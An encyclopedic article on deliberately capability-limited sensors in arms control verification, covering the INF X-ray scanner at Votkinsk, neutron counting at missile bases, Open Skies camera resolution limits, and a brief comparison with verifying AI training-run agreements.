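# Deliberately Capability-Limited Sensors in Arms Control Monitoring

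## What a capability limit is and why inspected states ask for one

Many arms control agreements let the parties monitor one another with instruments as well as people. Aircraft carry cameras over foreign bases, inspectors bring neutron counters to missile sites, and video cameras record the inside of nuclear plants between inspections. In several cases, the parties have deliberately made these instruments less capable than the technology of the day allowed. Such a capability limit is an agreed restriction that prevents a sensor from capturing, storing or reporting more than the agreement requires.

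The host is the state or company whose site is monitored, which treaties call the "inspected Party" or "observed Party". The inspector is the state or body that does the monitoring, which treaties call the "inspecting Party" or "observing Party". Two rival states usually take both roles in turn, because each limits its own weapons and verifies the other's. An international agency only inspects.

### What the inspector needs and what the host fears

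Inspectors need enough information to detect cheating, but the sensor that provides it can also reveal secrets of the host that the agreement doesn't cover. For example, a photograph sharp enough to count the missiles at a base may also show how to attack the base.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and build a bargaining model around it. In the model, one state (the host) can arm in secret and another (the inspector) can monitor it. The host keeps its promise not to arm only if the chance of getting caught is high enough that the loss of the deal outweighs the gain from arming. Opening its sites raises that chance, but may also improve the inspector's prospects in a war by revealing more about the host's forces. Past a certain point, the inspector does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. If no degree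 of openness satisfies both sides, they make no agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

In the model, a higher chance of detection never reduces exposure and usually increases it. A capability limit is an attempt to get the same chance of detection from a sensor that exposes less. Whether a given limit achieves this is a technical question that the model does not answer.

The historical cases that Coe and Vaynman collect show that a host may want to hide weakness as well as strength. In 1951 a CIA report on disarmament proposals warned that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but American disclosures more likely. It recommended limiting inspections even though it saw no other way to assure Soviet compliance. The British Admiralty had resisted inspection in 1932 because some stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and Britain could live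 with the shortage only as long as other countries did not know of it.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The Special Security Office, which concealed Iraq's weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not examine one activity without learning about the other. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq was instead hiding information about the regime's security. They cite captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime, and they reject the explanation, given in many accounts, that Iraq was bluffing to deter Iran.

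Negotiators have sometimes settled for narrower inspections. In talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of that class, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. It then decided it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American stealth technology and industrial processes. The final treaty relied on more limited measures, including a scanner at one Soviet missile plant that could identify a banned missile without exposing the details of permitted ones. Both governments knew that these measures would miss some violations.

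The same conflict now arises in artificial intelligence. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a set amount of computation. To check a declaration, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, records of chip use and measurements of network traffic. The same records could also reveal how quickly the host can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which facilities serve national security. Daley adds that a host has to consider what an adversary could infer from stored data years later, using better analytical tools than exist today, a worry that older treaties raised in milder form.

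Hosts controlled inspectors' visits to prevent unwanted disclosure long before they began to limit sensors. Managed access rules let a host shroud, restrict or route an inspection to protect secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. In nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. A host may request managed access during these checks on grounds of proliferation risk, safety, physical protection or commercial confidentiality. Under the definition in the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the arrangements must not stop the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the site holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists everyday precautions of this sort, such as escorting inspectors throughout a visit and putting soft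 covers over the warhead-carrying front ends of missiles. A capability limit applies the same idea to the instrument. It matters most where the instrument stays on site after the inspectors leave, or where it records far more than an escorted visitor could remember.

### Where a limit can sit

Data pass through a sensor in stages, and negotiators can set a limit at any of them. The earliest stage is capture, where weaker optics, shielding or a narrow field of view keep sensitive detail out of the instrument. The *Treaty on Open Skies* (2002), which lets its members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory, limits photographic cameras to a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres. Ground resolution is the smallest distance at which two objects can be told apart in an image. A limit at capture requires the least trust from the host, because nobody can later leak, copy or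 enhance detail that was never recorded.

Sometimes the inspector needs to check something about the secret itself, and a blurred measurement would not answer the question. Suppose a host declares that a sealed container holds more than an agreed mass of plutonium, and the exact mass is classified. The parties can then limit the processing instead. The device measures the mass, compares it with a threshold internally, and displays only whether the mass exceeds the threshold. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, call such a result an attribute, a non-sensitive indicator drawn from a sensitive measurement. Because the device briefly holds the secret, designers surround its electronics with an information barrier, meaning hardware and software that measure something secret but release only an agreed, minimal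 result.

A limit at release lets the sensor record freely but restricts what may leave the site. One example from the 2023 list of precautions is video cameras in monitored facilities that send no live feed to the outside. The host then depends on the people and institutions that eventually handle the recordings, and the historical record of such handlers is mixed. According to an IAEA report quoted in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the agency has had no substantiated case of improper disclosure since 1970. That is the agency's own account, and a well-hidden leak would not appear in it. In Iraq, the United States infiltrated the United Nations inspectors.

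The last option is to restrict when and where the sensor may operate. The *Treaty On Open Skies* requires every sensor to have a cover or similar device that prevents it from collecting data on the way to and from the agreed observation route. The crew can remove or operate this device only from outside the aircraft. The device is simple, and the host can check it by looking at it. Parties often combine limits. For example, an aircraft may carry a camera with capped resolution under a cover that stays on until the observation flight begins.

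Wherever it is applied, a capability limit can make a monitoring test more likely to pass a violation (a missed detection), flag lawful activity (a false alarm), or both. The IAEA usually sets the false-alarm probability at a small value such as 1 per cent. It plans its sampling of nuclear material for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, so the chance of a missed detection is 80, 50 or 10 per cent.

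### Two kinds of trust in one device

An agreed limit is of little use to a host that cannot tell whether the device obeys it. Host assurance is the host's grounds for believing that a device does nothing beyond its declared function, while authentication is the inspector's grounds for believing that the device's readings are genuine and unaltered.

The vocabulary varies between fields. Specialists in warhead inspection usually call host assurance "certification", but under Open Skies that word means the joint procedure by which states test and approve an aircraft type and its sensors. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) warn in *Authentication Procedures* that "authentication" also has two meanings, since American specialists apply it to the equipment and the IAEA applies it to the validity of the data.

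In principle, the two kinds of trust have the same requirements. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, reduces both to one test: whether the equipment performs the agreed functions and has no others. MacArthur and colleagues listed design principles for each side and found the lists almost identical. Both include simplicity, minimal functionality and fully inspectable parts.

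The host has to worry that a device supplied by the inspector contains a concealed recorder or transmitter, while the inspector has to worry that a device supplied by the host will report "pass" whatever is in front of it. Buying an ordinary commercial instrument does not solve this, because Brotz counts a device as provided by the last party to have sole control of it. A detector that the host bought and kept until the inspectors arrived is therefore host-provided. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that a backdoor could let a dishonest inspector extract secrets or a dishonest host fake a genuine result.

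Each party would therefore like to be the last to examine the device in private, but only one of them can be, and a private examination is also an opportunity to tamper. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how New START, the US–Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, handled this. An inspector that supplied the equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination, with the inspector present, and kept it in its own storage between uses. The inspector then used a calibration source to check that the detectors still responded to neutrons, but did little or nothing to test the counter's software for tampering.

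That was tolerable because the instrument only counted neutrons, mostly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. A more detailed measurement gives the host more ways to cheat. Vavrek and colleagues describe a scenario in which a host adds code to a gamma-ray detector so that, during the known hours of an inspection, the software counts a random tenth of the detected particles twice. The host then presents a warhead from which it has removed a tenth of the gamma-emitting fissile material, and the reading looks normal. Over many warheads, the removed material would add up to a secret stockpile.

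Some agreements gave the host a veto over inspection equipment. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* of the INF Treaty let the host reject any item that could perform "functions unconnected with the inspection requirements". The leader of the inspection team could explain why the item was appropriate. If the escort remained unconvinced, the item went back to the inspectors' aircraft or into locked storage instead of to the site, and both team leaders recorded their views for higher authorities. Under such a rule, the inspector has to persuade the host, who can refuse a device because of its extra capabilities even if nobody has misused them.

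MacArthur and colleagues propose a less one-sided arrangement. The parties design the device together and build several copies. The host examines all of them, and the inspector then randomly picks one to use in the inspection and at least one more to take home and dismantle. The host never loses confidence in the copy that measures its secrets, and a host that had doctored the copies could not know which ones the inspector would dismantle. Both sides must keep track of the copies throughout, and the scheme's designers concede that it could become cumbersome and expensive.

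They also notice that the two sides start from unequal demands. The host wants total confidence that nothing will leak, while the inspector settles for "appropriate" confidence in the readings. Between rival states, this inequality is smaller because each side will be both host and inspector, and either can veto a design. Reciprocity does much less to reduce it when the host never becomes an inspector, as with a state under IAEA safeguards or perhaps a company running an AI data center.

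Complex equipment is harder for both sides to check. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), nobody can currently inspect the sub-micron circuitry of a modern chip completely by physical means. Using well-understood computers from the 1980s reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because they also run stored software that someone has to authenticate.

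Four kinds of evidence help show whether capability limits work. Treaty practice shows what states accepted when their own secrets were at stake, but less about what leaked. Field exercises show what works with real crews and equipment, though usually without a host who is determined to cheat. Laboratory tests show what is technically possible, which can be far from what governments will use. Los Alamos National Laboratory demonstrated a measuring system behind an information barrier in August 2000, as Kouzes and colleagues record, yet *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) still attributed the lack of practical warhead authentication over more than fifty years to the fear of leaks. Analysis shows how a limit affects missed detections and false alarms, but its reliability depends on its assumptions about how a host would cheat.

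## The X-ray scanner at the Votkinsk missile plant

The INF Treaty of December 1987 gave the United States the right to X-ray Soviet missiles as they left the factory. The Soviet Union then negotiated limits on what the X-rays could show. The scanner, called CargoScan, went into routine use outside the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant in March 1990. Public sources describe its technical limits and the dispute that delayed it.

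### Two missiles in similar canisters

The treaty banned the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that Votkinsk had assembled, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the plant went on assembling. Both missiles left the plant by rail inside a launch canister, a closed tube that also serves as the missile's launcher.

Joseph Harahan's official American history of the inspections is available online from the Federation of American Scientists. According to its chapter *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had similar first stages, canisters close in size and weight, and railcars that looked alike. The main difference was inside. The SS-20 had two stages, with a second stage 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25 had three, with a second stage 3.07 metres long. The inspectors therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference in a second stage they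 could not see.

Ritter (2022), who served as an inspector at Votkinsk, dates the problem to November 1987, weeks before the signing, when Soviet negotiators told the Americans how alike the first stages were. The United States had earlier outlined a plan for permanent monitoring at the factory gate, as part of a deal that would have let the Soviet Union keep some SS-20s in Asia. Ritter writes that the Soviet side found this plan so intrusive that it quickly accepted a total ban instead, but that both governments revived the plan at the last minute. Harahan instead writes that Soviet negotiators in Geneva themselves proposed that Americans weigh, measure and image the outgoing railcars.

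Under the final treaty, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gate and watched it around the clock, but could not enter the plant. Eight times a year they could choose a canister at random and have it opened. These inspections deterred large-scale cheating more than small-scale cheating. In a hypothetical year when 80 canisters left the plant and one held an SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If ten held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about two in three.

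Scanning every missile would close that gap. According to the FAS history, the American government did not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational until the scanner worked.

### What the scanner could record

CargoScan had a pulsed X-ray source on one side of a rail spur and an array of detectors on the other. A cable pulled the closed railcar between them, and the machine built up an image column by column as the car moved. According to the Los Angeles Times report *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (June 1989), the 9-million-electron-volt machine cost between $6 million and $14 million and did not exist before the treaty. Depending on its power and field of view, it could have revealed details of the rocket motor, even the composition of the solid fuel. The Soviets had good reason to care about this because the SS-25 was among their most modern missiles.

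The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed on 21 December 1989, restricted the picture in both directions. Along the missile, the picture covered 339 centimetres, made up of the 307-centimetre cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage, 25 centimetres on the side where imaging began and 7 centimetres on the other. The margins allowed for uncertainty about the missile's position in the railcar and kept the important points away from the edges of the picture, where the quality might be poor.

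From top to bottom, the image covered only two strips of the canister. One ran from the top down to 69.5 centimetres above the missile's centre line, and the other ran from the bottom up to 69.5 centimetres below it. The image left out the 139-centimetre band between them.

The strips were enough to identify the missile. A motor casing is a cylinder with curved ends, and the outline of each end crosses both lines. The Memorandum required the picture to show these four crossing points. The distance between the points at opposite ends indicated the length of the stage, and the casing's upper and lower edges gave its diameter. On an SS-20, the points at opposite ends would have been roughly 20 centimetres closer together.

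Leaving out the middle protected the host well because an X-ray that crosses a cylinder 69.5 centimetres above its axis passes only through material at least that far from the axis. The strips could therefore show the casing and whatever lay just inside it, but nothing near the core, such as the hollow channel that usually runs down the middle of a solid-fuel motor. The beam spread out from a point, so the true boundary was about a centimetre nearer the axis.

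The Memorandum also gives the picture a "nominal resolution" of 7.2 millimetres, meaning the length of railcar that one pixel represents. Calculating that length from other figures in the same annex gives 9 millimetres. The railcar moved at 18 centimetres per second, the source fired 60 pulses per second, and each pixel needed three pulses, so the machine completed 20 pixels for every 18 centimetres of railcar.

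The rules let the speed vary by 20 per cent either way. A pixel covered 7.2 millimetres at the slowest permitted speed, 14.4 centimetres per second, and 10.8 millimetres at the fastest. The alternative setting for 50-hertz electricity, with a speed of 15 centimetres per second and 50 pulses per second, gives the same pixel sizes. The stated 7.2 millimetres therefore matches the sharpest image the rules allowed, and the usual image was coarser. The minimum speed also limited the scanner's capability, because a slower pass would have put more pixels on the missile.

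The 20-centimetre difference between the two second stages spanned about 22 pixels at the usual speed and 28 at the slowest, which left plenty of room for error in the one measurement the inspectors needed. Telling two small features apart normally takes at least two pixels, so even at the slowest speed the picture would have blurred together details less than about 14 millimetres apart along the missile.

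The annex also required the source and detectors to stay fastened in place during the exposure, which ruled out taking views from several angles and reconstructing a cross-section. It listed the energies of the X-rays, interval by interval, and capped the dose rate at 780 rads per minute one metre from the source, or 670 with 50-hertz power. A stronger beam can give a clearer picture through thick material, and comparing pictures taken at different energies can help to distinguish materials. The Memorandum does not explain these caps, which may have served safety as much as secrecy because the beam passed through a loaded rocket motor.

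### How the host enforced the limits

Much of the protection depended on how the crew set up the machine. The X-ray beam spread in a thin vertical fan of 28.5 degrees. With the source 3 metres from the wall of a railcar 3.1 metres wide, the fan was about 2.3 metres tall at the middle of the car. That was tall enough to cross the forbidden band as well as the two strips, so the host took part in every scan.

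Before a scan, the host attached markers to the outside of the railcar at the two ends of the permitted zone. It gave the inspectors the data they needed to set the height of the detector array, and then confirmed the setting. It could also put up its own shielding to keep the beam away from the rest of the missile. As the car moved past, the inspectors used a mechanical shutter to turn the beam on when the first marker came into view and off at the second. The car moved at 18 centimetres per second, so the permitted zone took about 19 seconds to pass.

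To check for itself where the beam had gone, the host placed small radiation detectors on the side of the railcar nearest the source, some inside the permitted zone and some outside it. The Memorandum named two candidate types. Ionization chambers measure the electric charge that radiation releases in a gas, and thermoluminescent sensors store energy from the radiation and release it as light when heated. The parties had three months after the scanner's installation to test both and could use both if they disagreed on which was better.

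Between scans, the detectors stayed in a tamper-resistant container under joint control. An inspector and an escort confirmed that each one read zero, then exposed two randomly chosen detectors to a known dose to check the calibration. After the scan, the two sides read the thermoluminescent sensors together. The host read the ionization chambers first, then the inspectors did.

The host could also measure the beam's power with its own equipment and record when the beam went on and off. Since both sides knew the permitted scanning speed, the host could roughly check from those times alone how much of the missile the inspectors had X-rayed. The inspectors had to tell the host before switching on the machine, even for a test.

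If the picture covered too much, the inspectors had to erase it from the machine's memory while the host watched, then repeat the scan. Both sides explained the incident in that month's inspection report. Erasure was the host's weakest safeguard, because the host had to trust that no second copy existed.

The rules also protected the inspectors. If the picture missed part of the agreed zone, they could send the railcar through again, so the host gained nothing by misplacing the markers. If the picture was too poor to rule out an SS-20, they could check the machine against criteria the parties would agree on at installation. But the inspectors bore most of the risk of a breakdown. If they could not repair the scanner within four hours, the missile could leave unscanned, unless the host or an event outside anyone's control had caused the fault. Each picture was stored at the portal, and both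 sides signed paper copies for the monthly report.

*Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) describes a cargo scanner at the Port of Tacoma, Washington, as a direct descendant of the Votkinsk system. It examined some 2,676 cargoes in three months. Cargo inspectors want to see as much of a container as possible, which suggests that the negotiated rules, rather than any weakness in the method, limited the Votkinsk scanner to two narrow strips.

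### The Soviet scanner planned for Utah

Soviet inspectors monitored the gate of the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned American Pershing II. According to the notes to the FAS history, the wider Hercules complex also produced motors for the MX, Trident and Midgetman missiles. The United States did not assemble a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Soviet inspectors had an easier task than the Americans at Votkinsk. They had to confirm that no stage leaving the plant was the longest stage of a Pershing II.

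The treaty gave Soviet inspectors the right to use imaging equipment at Magna. The Memorandum suspended that right while both governments accepted a simpler arrangement, in which the inspectors looked at and measured every missile stage at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres across. Either government could end the arrangement by giving notice, which would start a nine-month period for installing a scanner.

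The specification for that scanner was only a few lines long. The scanner would produce an overall two-dimensional image and take accurate measurements, with a resolution "not better than 10.0 millimeters". The parties were to agree later on the type of radiation source and the methods of use. Before installation, the Soviet side would also have had to explain which design features prevented the machine from imaging excluded parts of a missile.

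The Votkinsk specification describes a particular American machine, so the host has to calculate the sharpest picture it could take from its speed and pulse rate. The Magna specification sets an explicit resolution limit of 10 millimetres, which would apply to any machine the Soviet Union chose. That is coarser than the 7.2 millimetres allowed at Votkinsk, but it would have been enough to measure a stage more than three metres long.

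The simpler arrangement also helped the United States protect its secrets, because an inspector with a tape measure learns the length and diameter of a rocket stage but cannot see inside it, as one with an X-ray machine can. The Los Angeles Times found a similar contrast in the rest of the equipment. The Americans at Votkinsk used 28 television cameras and an infrared system that fed vehicle dimensions to a computer, while the Soviet inspectors at Magna used four cameras and a pole with black and white stripes. The newspaper concluded that the United States had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill" and that complex instruments had caused delays.

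### The dispute of February and March 1990

CargoScan was the most delayed of those instruments. The Americans had expected it to be working by the end of December 1988, but they were still testing it in the United States the following summer. Senator Jesse Helms, a leading opponent of the treaty, used the delay to attack it. The Soviets meanwhile asked for extensive test results and documents to show that the machine would collect only what the treaty allowed. According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials privately called these requests reasonable.

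Ritter attributes part of the trouble to the two governments' haste in adopting gate monitoring. The United States did not have the detailed blueprints and design drawings that might have reassured the Soviets. According to the FAS history, in June 1989 Soviet officials still had to approve the system's technical documents, and later its equipment and operating procedures, before scanning could begin.

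The parties settled the size of the picture, the detectors and the rule on erasure before the crisis, when they signed the Memorandum in December 1989. American crews installed the X-ray source in January 1990. American experts tested it and declared it ready, according to the FAS history, but the Soviet side had not agreed that it was.

In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about magnetic tape storage, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each objection and cited the treaty and the Memorandum as his authority to use the machine, but the Soviet officials disagreed. In *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015), Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalled somewhat different Soviet concerns about the scanner's operating parameters, its effect on the missile's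 solid fuel and the design details it might reveal.

On 1 March, the plant sent out a railcar that it declared to contain a missile. The inspectors looked inside the car and measured the canister by hand. Peterson then asked for a scan, but the Soviet officials refused to move the car into the scanner. The two sides agreed to put it in a heated inspection building within the American compound, where the Americans watched it constantly while the two governments consulted.

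It stayed there until 9 March. Lifflander recalled that the Soviet guards put their weapons on the floor while the two sides tossed a foam football around. He rejected a newspaper column's claim that guards had drawn pistols on American technicians. The factory was impatient because the Defence Ministry would fine it for late deliveries. Soviet staff told the Americans that the bill had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would help to pay.

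According to the FAS history, plant officials announced on the evening of 9 March that they would move the railcar out immediately and send more missiles out without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its treaty rights, then had photographs taken and asked the hosts to open the canister, which they did. Later that day, two more railcars carrying missiles left after only a manual inspection. In all, three missiles left the plant unscanned, despite American objections.

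After Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, the two governments sent experts to Votkinsk. George Look led the American group and Lev Kokurin led the Soviet one. The experts spent five days reviewing technical questions and procedures with the officers and officials on site. By the end of March, the inspectors were scanning departing missiles.

The official history and Lifflander's memoir agree on the main events but differ on some details. In the official version, the Soviet side announced the departure and Peterson responded by asking to see inside the canister. In Lifflander's version, the American commander asked first, and the inspectors shone their flashlights along the missile and made out the three stages of an SS-25. The Soviet side then took the railcar out of the building and again demanded that it leave unscanned. Lifflander does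 not mention the two other missiles.

The legal descriptions differ more sharply. Lifflander wrote that the Americans declared the incident a treaty "ambiguity" and not a violation. But *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) reproduces part of a March 1993 government report that lists the ten-day refusal among Soviet violations of the treaty. The site team may have used the milder word before Washington reached its formal judgement. Harahan relied on the site commander's record from 10 March 1990, a State Department press release and a 1991 government report on Soviet noncompliance, whereas Lifflander was writing from memory 25 years later. Both accounts are American, so they give the reasons for the Soviet objections second-hand.

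Hafemeister, who worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from 1990 to 1992, considered none of the listed INF violations militarily significant. The inspectors had seen inside the first canister, but for the two later missiles they had only the canisters' outside dimensions, which were nearly the same for the two missile types.

None of these sources specifies what the experts changed. The official history mentions "technical and operational steps that addressed Soviet concerns" and adds that these did not affect the scanner's ability to work within the Memorandum. The 1993 report states that the Soviet side had objected to American procedures, "which were then modified for Soviet acceptance". Ritter credits an Army lieutenant, John Sartorius, with crafting the compromise but does not give its terms. These accounts suggest that the Americans changed how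 they operated the machine, and perhaps how they stored its data, but kept the agreed limits on the picture.

The Memorandum may help explain why an agreed limit did not prevent the dispute. It lists magnetic tape drives among the data centre's equipment, but its rule on excessive images requires erasure from the scanner's "memory". A picture copied to tape could survive that erasure, which may be why the Soviet officials objected to tape storage. The three months for testing the radiation detectors also had not run out if they began when the X-ray source was installed in January. Although Peterson could point out that the signed text authorized scanning, the Soviet officials could object that the parties might not yet have finished setting up the safeguards in it.

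The Soviet Union received a formal protest over the refusal and a place on the American list of violations, but it also obtained changes to the procedures. The United States got its scanner into operation but lost the chance to scan three missiles.

### Counting neutrons at the missile bases

The scanner covered missiles leaving the factory. The Soviet Union also planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and the Americans feared that an SS-25 canister on a mobile launcher might conceal an SS-20. For these bases, the treaty provided a second limited instrument, a neutron detector. It measured neutrons from the missiles' warheads, which the factory did not install. An SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 carried one, and according to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the two missiles emitted different patterns of fast neutrons.

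The inspectors needed a reference for comparison, so in the summer of 1989 a special American team took benchmark measurements at one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s. Their Soviet escorts confirmed the measurements on site. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* sets out the benchmark procedure. The host presents nine canisters of each type, and the inspectors choose two of each. The inspectors watch while the host takes readings on a grid with 57 points below the canister, nine along its top and seven up one side. The parties can add up to 24 more points.

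At each point, the host takes two readings and adds a third if the first two differ by more than 30 per cent. The benchmark is the average for the two missiles of the same type. The inspectors then choose one canister of each type for opening, to confirm that the benchmark came from the missile the host declared.

In routine inspections, the inspectors could measure at most ten points below a canister and four along its top, compared with at least 73 in the benchmark. If every reading was within 50 per cent of the SS-25 benchmark for that point, the parties treated the missile as an SS-25. If any reading fell outside that range, the host had to open the canister. Until the parties agreed on another procedure, this meant removing the front cover and opening portholes in the front section.

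The wide tolerance allowed for differences between individual missiles and measurements. The test could still expose an SS-20 because the expected difference was large. If three warheads produced three times as many neutrons as one, a host could pass only by blocking at least half of the neutrons at every point the inspectors might choose. Real warheads would not follow this ratio exactly, so the Memorandum required the parties to confirm, before using the test, that the two missile types differed sufficiently in both the level and the pattern of their neutrons.

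Like the X-ray scanner, the neutron detector provided only narrow information about the missile's type. It measured neutron intensity at each point and produced no image of the warhead. The host could buy one of three detectors the Americans delivered and had 30 days to decide whether to allow them.

The procedure for handling errors was more lenient for the neutron test than for the scanner. A false alarm required the host to open one canister and did not amount to an accusation of cheating. To guard against a missed detection, the inspectors could choose one canister to be opened at the end of every such inspection, even if all the readings had matched the benchmark.

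## How the Open Skies Treaty limited its cameras

The Open Skies Treaty limited the capability of sensors that could be flown over almost any point in a country, whereas the INF instruments measured one missile at a time at a place both sides knew. Twenty-six states from NATO and the former Warsaw Pact, including successor states of the Soviet Union, signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, and it came into force on 1 January 2002. Each member had to accept a yearly quota of unarmed observation flights. The full quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and fewer for smaller countries.

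A host could not close an area for reasons of national security. *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004), a United Nations study, records that trial flights passed over the White House and Russian missile silos. The host saw the flight plan about 24 hours before take-off, which gave it enough time to move or cover sensitive equipment. Every member could buy a copy of the images, so the host had to assume that anything the cameras recorded would reach all the others. It therefore relied on the sensor limits for much of its protection.

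The United States later left the treaty. According to the European Leadership Network's *Open Skies in the Arctic* (2021), Russia announced in January 2021 that it would begin withdrawing too, and it left that December.

### Four permitted sensors

Article IV of the *Treaty On Open Skies* allowed four types of sensor and set the finest ground resolution each could have. The limit was 30 centimetres for photographic and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners, which record the heat that objects give off, and 3 metres for radar. An aircraft could carry one panoramic camera, one camera pointing straight down and one pointing to each side. The radar could look to the left or the right, but not both at once, and cover a strip no more than 25 kilometres wide.

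Every sensor had to be commercially available to all members. This kept secret military equipment off the aircraft and let small states buy the same cameras as large ones. The treaty also banned the aircraft from collecting, processing, relaying or recording electronic signals, or carrying equipment to do so, except as needed for the agreed sensors, the operation of the aircraft, the labelling of images and a display for checking that the sensors worked. Without this ban, an observation aircraft could have recorded the host's radio and radar signals. The crew also could not send images to a satellite or ground station during the flight, because an attacker could have used them to choose targets.

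Once the treaty was fully in effect, a host that exercised its right to supply the aircraft had to provide every type of sensor at the maximum permitted capability, so the limit was also a minimum. Otherwise, the host could have met the 30-centimetre limit with a camera so weak that it had to be flown very low and saw only a narrow strip. A decision of June 1992 required the host's panoramic camera to achieve 30 centimetres from at least 8,000 metres, with a field of view of at least 93 degrees. Over flat ground, that covers a strip about 17 kilometres wide, although only the part near the aircraft's path is as sharp as the treaty allows.

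### Where the numbers came from

In May 1990, the Western states proposed a much longer list of sensors, including air samplers, magnetometers, gravity meters and spectrometers. The Soviet Union would accept only photographic cameras and a radar with 10-metre resolution. In August, Baker and Shevardnadze agreed that the sensors should work in all weathers. In practice this meant radar, which works through cloud and at night, and the parties eventually settled on a resolution of 3 metres. Dunay and colleagues consider this too coarse to detect individual vehicles reliably.

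The Western states also obtained infrared scanners, which help in northern winters when daylight is short. *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) describes the 50-centimetre limit as a compromise between the resolution of the cameras and the performance of commercial infrared equipment at a height of about 1,000 metres. Russia objected to a general category for electronic cameras because its technology lagged behind the West's. The negotiators instead created a category for video cameras, which the Western states accepted because it left room for better electronic cameras later.

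The origin of the 30-centimetre figure is less certain. Dunay and colleagues cite a private communication from a lieutenant colonel in Stockholm, who recalled that talks on conventional forces in 1984 and 1985 had envisaged this limit for aerial inspections. They are more confident about its purpose, which was to let inspectors identify major weapon systems reliably but not analyse them in detail.

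### Two meanings of 30 centimetres

The limit's success depended on how the parties measured resolution. They used a calibration target on the ground, with black and white bars that become narrower in steps. Photo analysts traditionally measure resolution as the combined width of one black bar and the white space beside it. By that measure, a camera with a resolution of 30 centimetres could separate bars 15 centimetres wide.

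Annex D of the *Treaty On Open Skies* instead gives the resolution as the width of a single bar. A camera at the treaty limit can just separate 30-centimetre bars with 30-centimetre spaces, which is 60 centimetres by the traditional measure. Dunay and colleagues attribute this change to a decision made three months after the signing, and say it surprised many observers and disappointed many participants. However, the signed annex already contained the single-bar rule, which supports their suggestion that the negotiators had the coarser measure in mind from the start.

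The single-bar measure is close to pixel size, the width of ground that one pixel covers, which manufacturers usually quote for digital cameras and satellites. Pixels 30 centimetres wide can just record alternating 30-centimetre bars if the bars line up with the pixels. A treaty image at 30 centimetres is therefore roughly comparable to a satellite image sold as 30-centimetre.

The treaty text resolves a similar ambiguity in radar resolution. A resolution of 3 metres, measured by how wide a single point appears in the image, corresponds to being able to distinguish two metal reflectors whose centres are at least 5 metres apart.

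### What an analyst could see

Dunay and colleagues reproduce a table of the approximate ground resolution that analysts need for different tasks. Detection means noticing an object's presence. General identification means recognising its class, such as a tank or a truck, and precise identification means recognising its model, such as a T-72 tank. Description covers dimensions and components, such as the calibre of a gun, and technical analysis means studying a specific piece of equipment in detail. Selected rows follow, converted to centimetres.

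| Object | Detection | General identification | Precise identification | Description | Technical analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 150 | 60 | 30 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Rockets and artillery | 100 | 60 | 15 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Aircraft | 450 | 150 | 100 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Missile sites | 300 | 150 | 60 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Surface ships | 750–1,500 | 450 | 60 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Nuclear weapon components | 250 | 150 | 30 | 3 | 1.5 |

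Dunay and colleagues assume that the table uses the traditional measure, so they compare its figures with 60 centimetres. An Open Skies photograph would then let an analyst tell a tank from a truck, but not one model of tank from another. The analyst could identify models of aircraft and ships, which are larger. If the treaty had used the traditional measure for its 30-centimetre limit, analysts could also have identified models of vehicles, such as the T-72 tank, and described missile sites.

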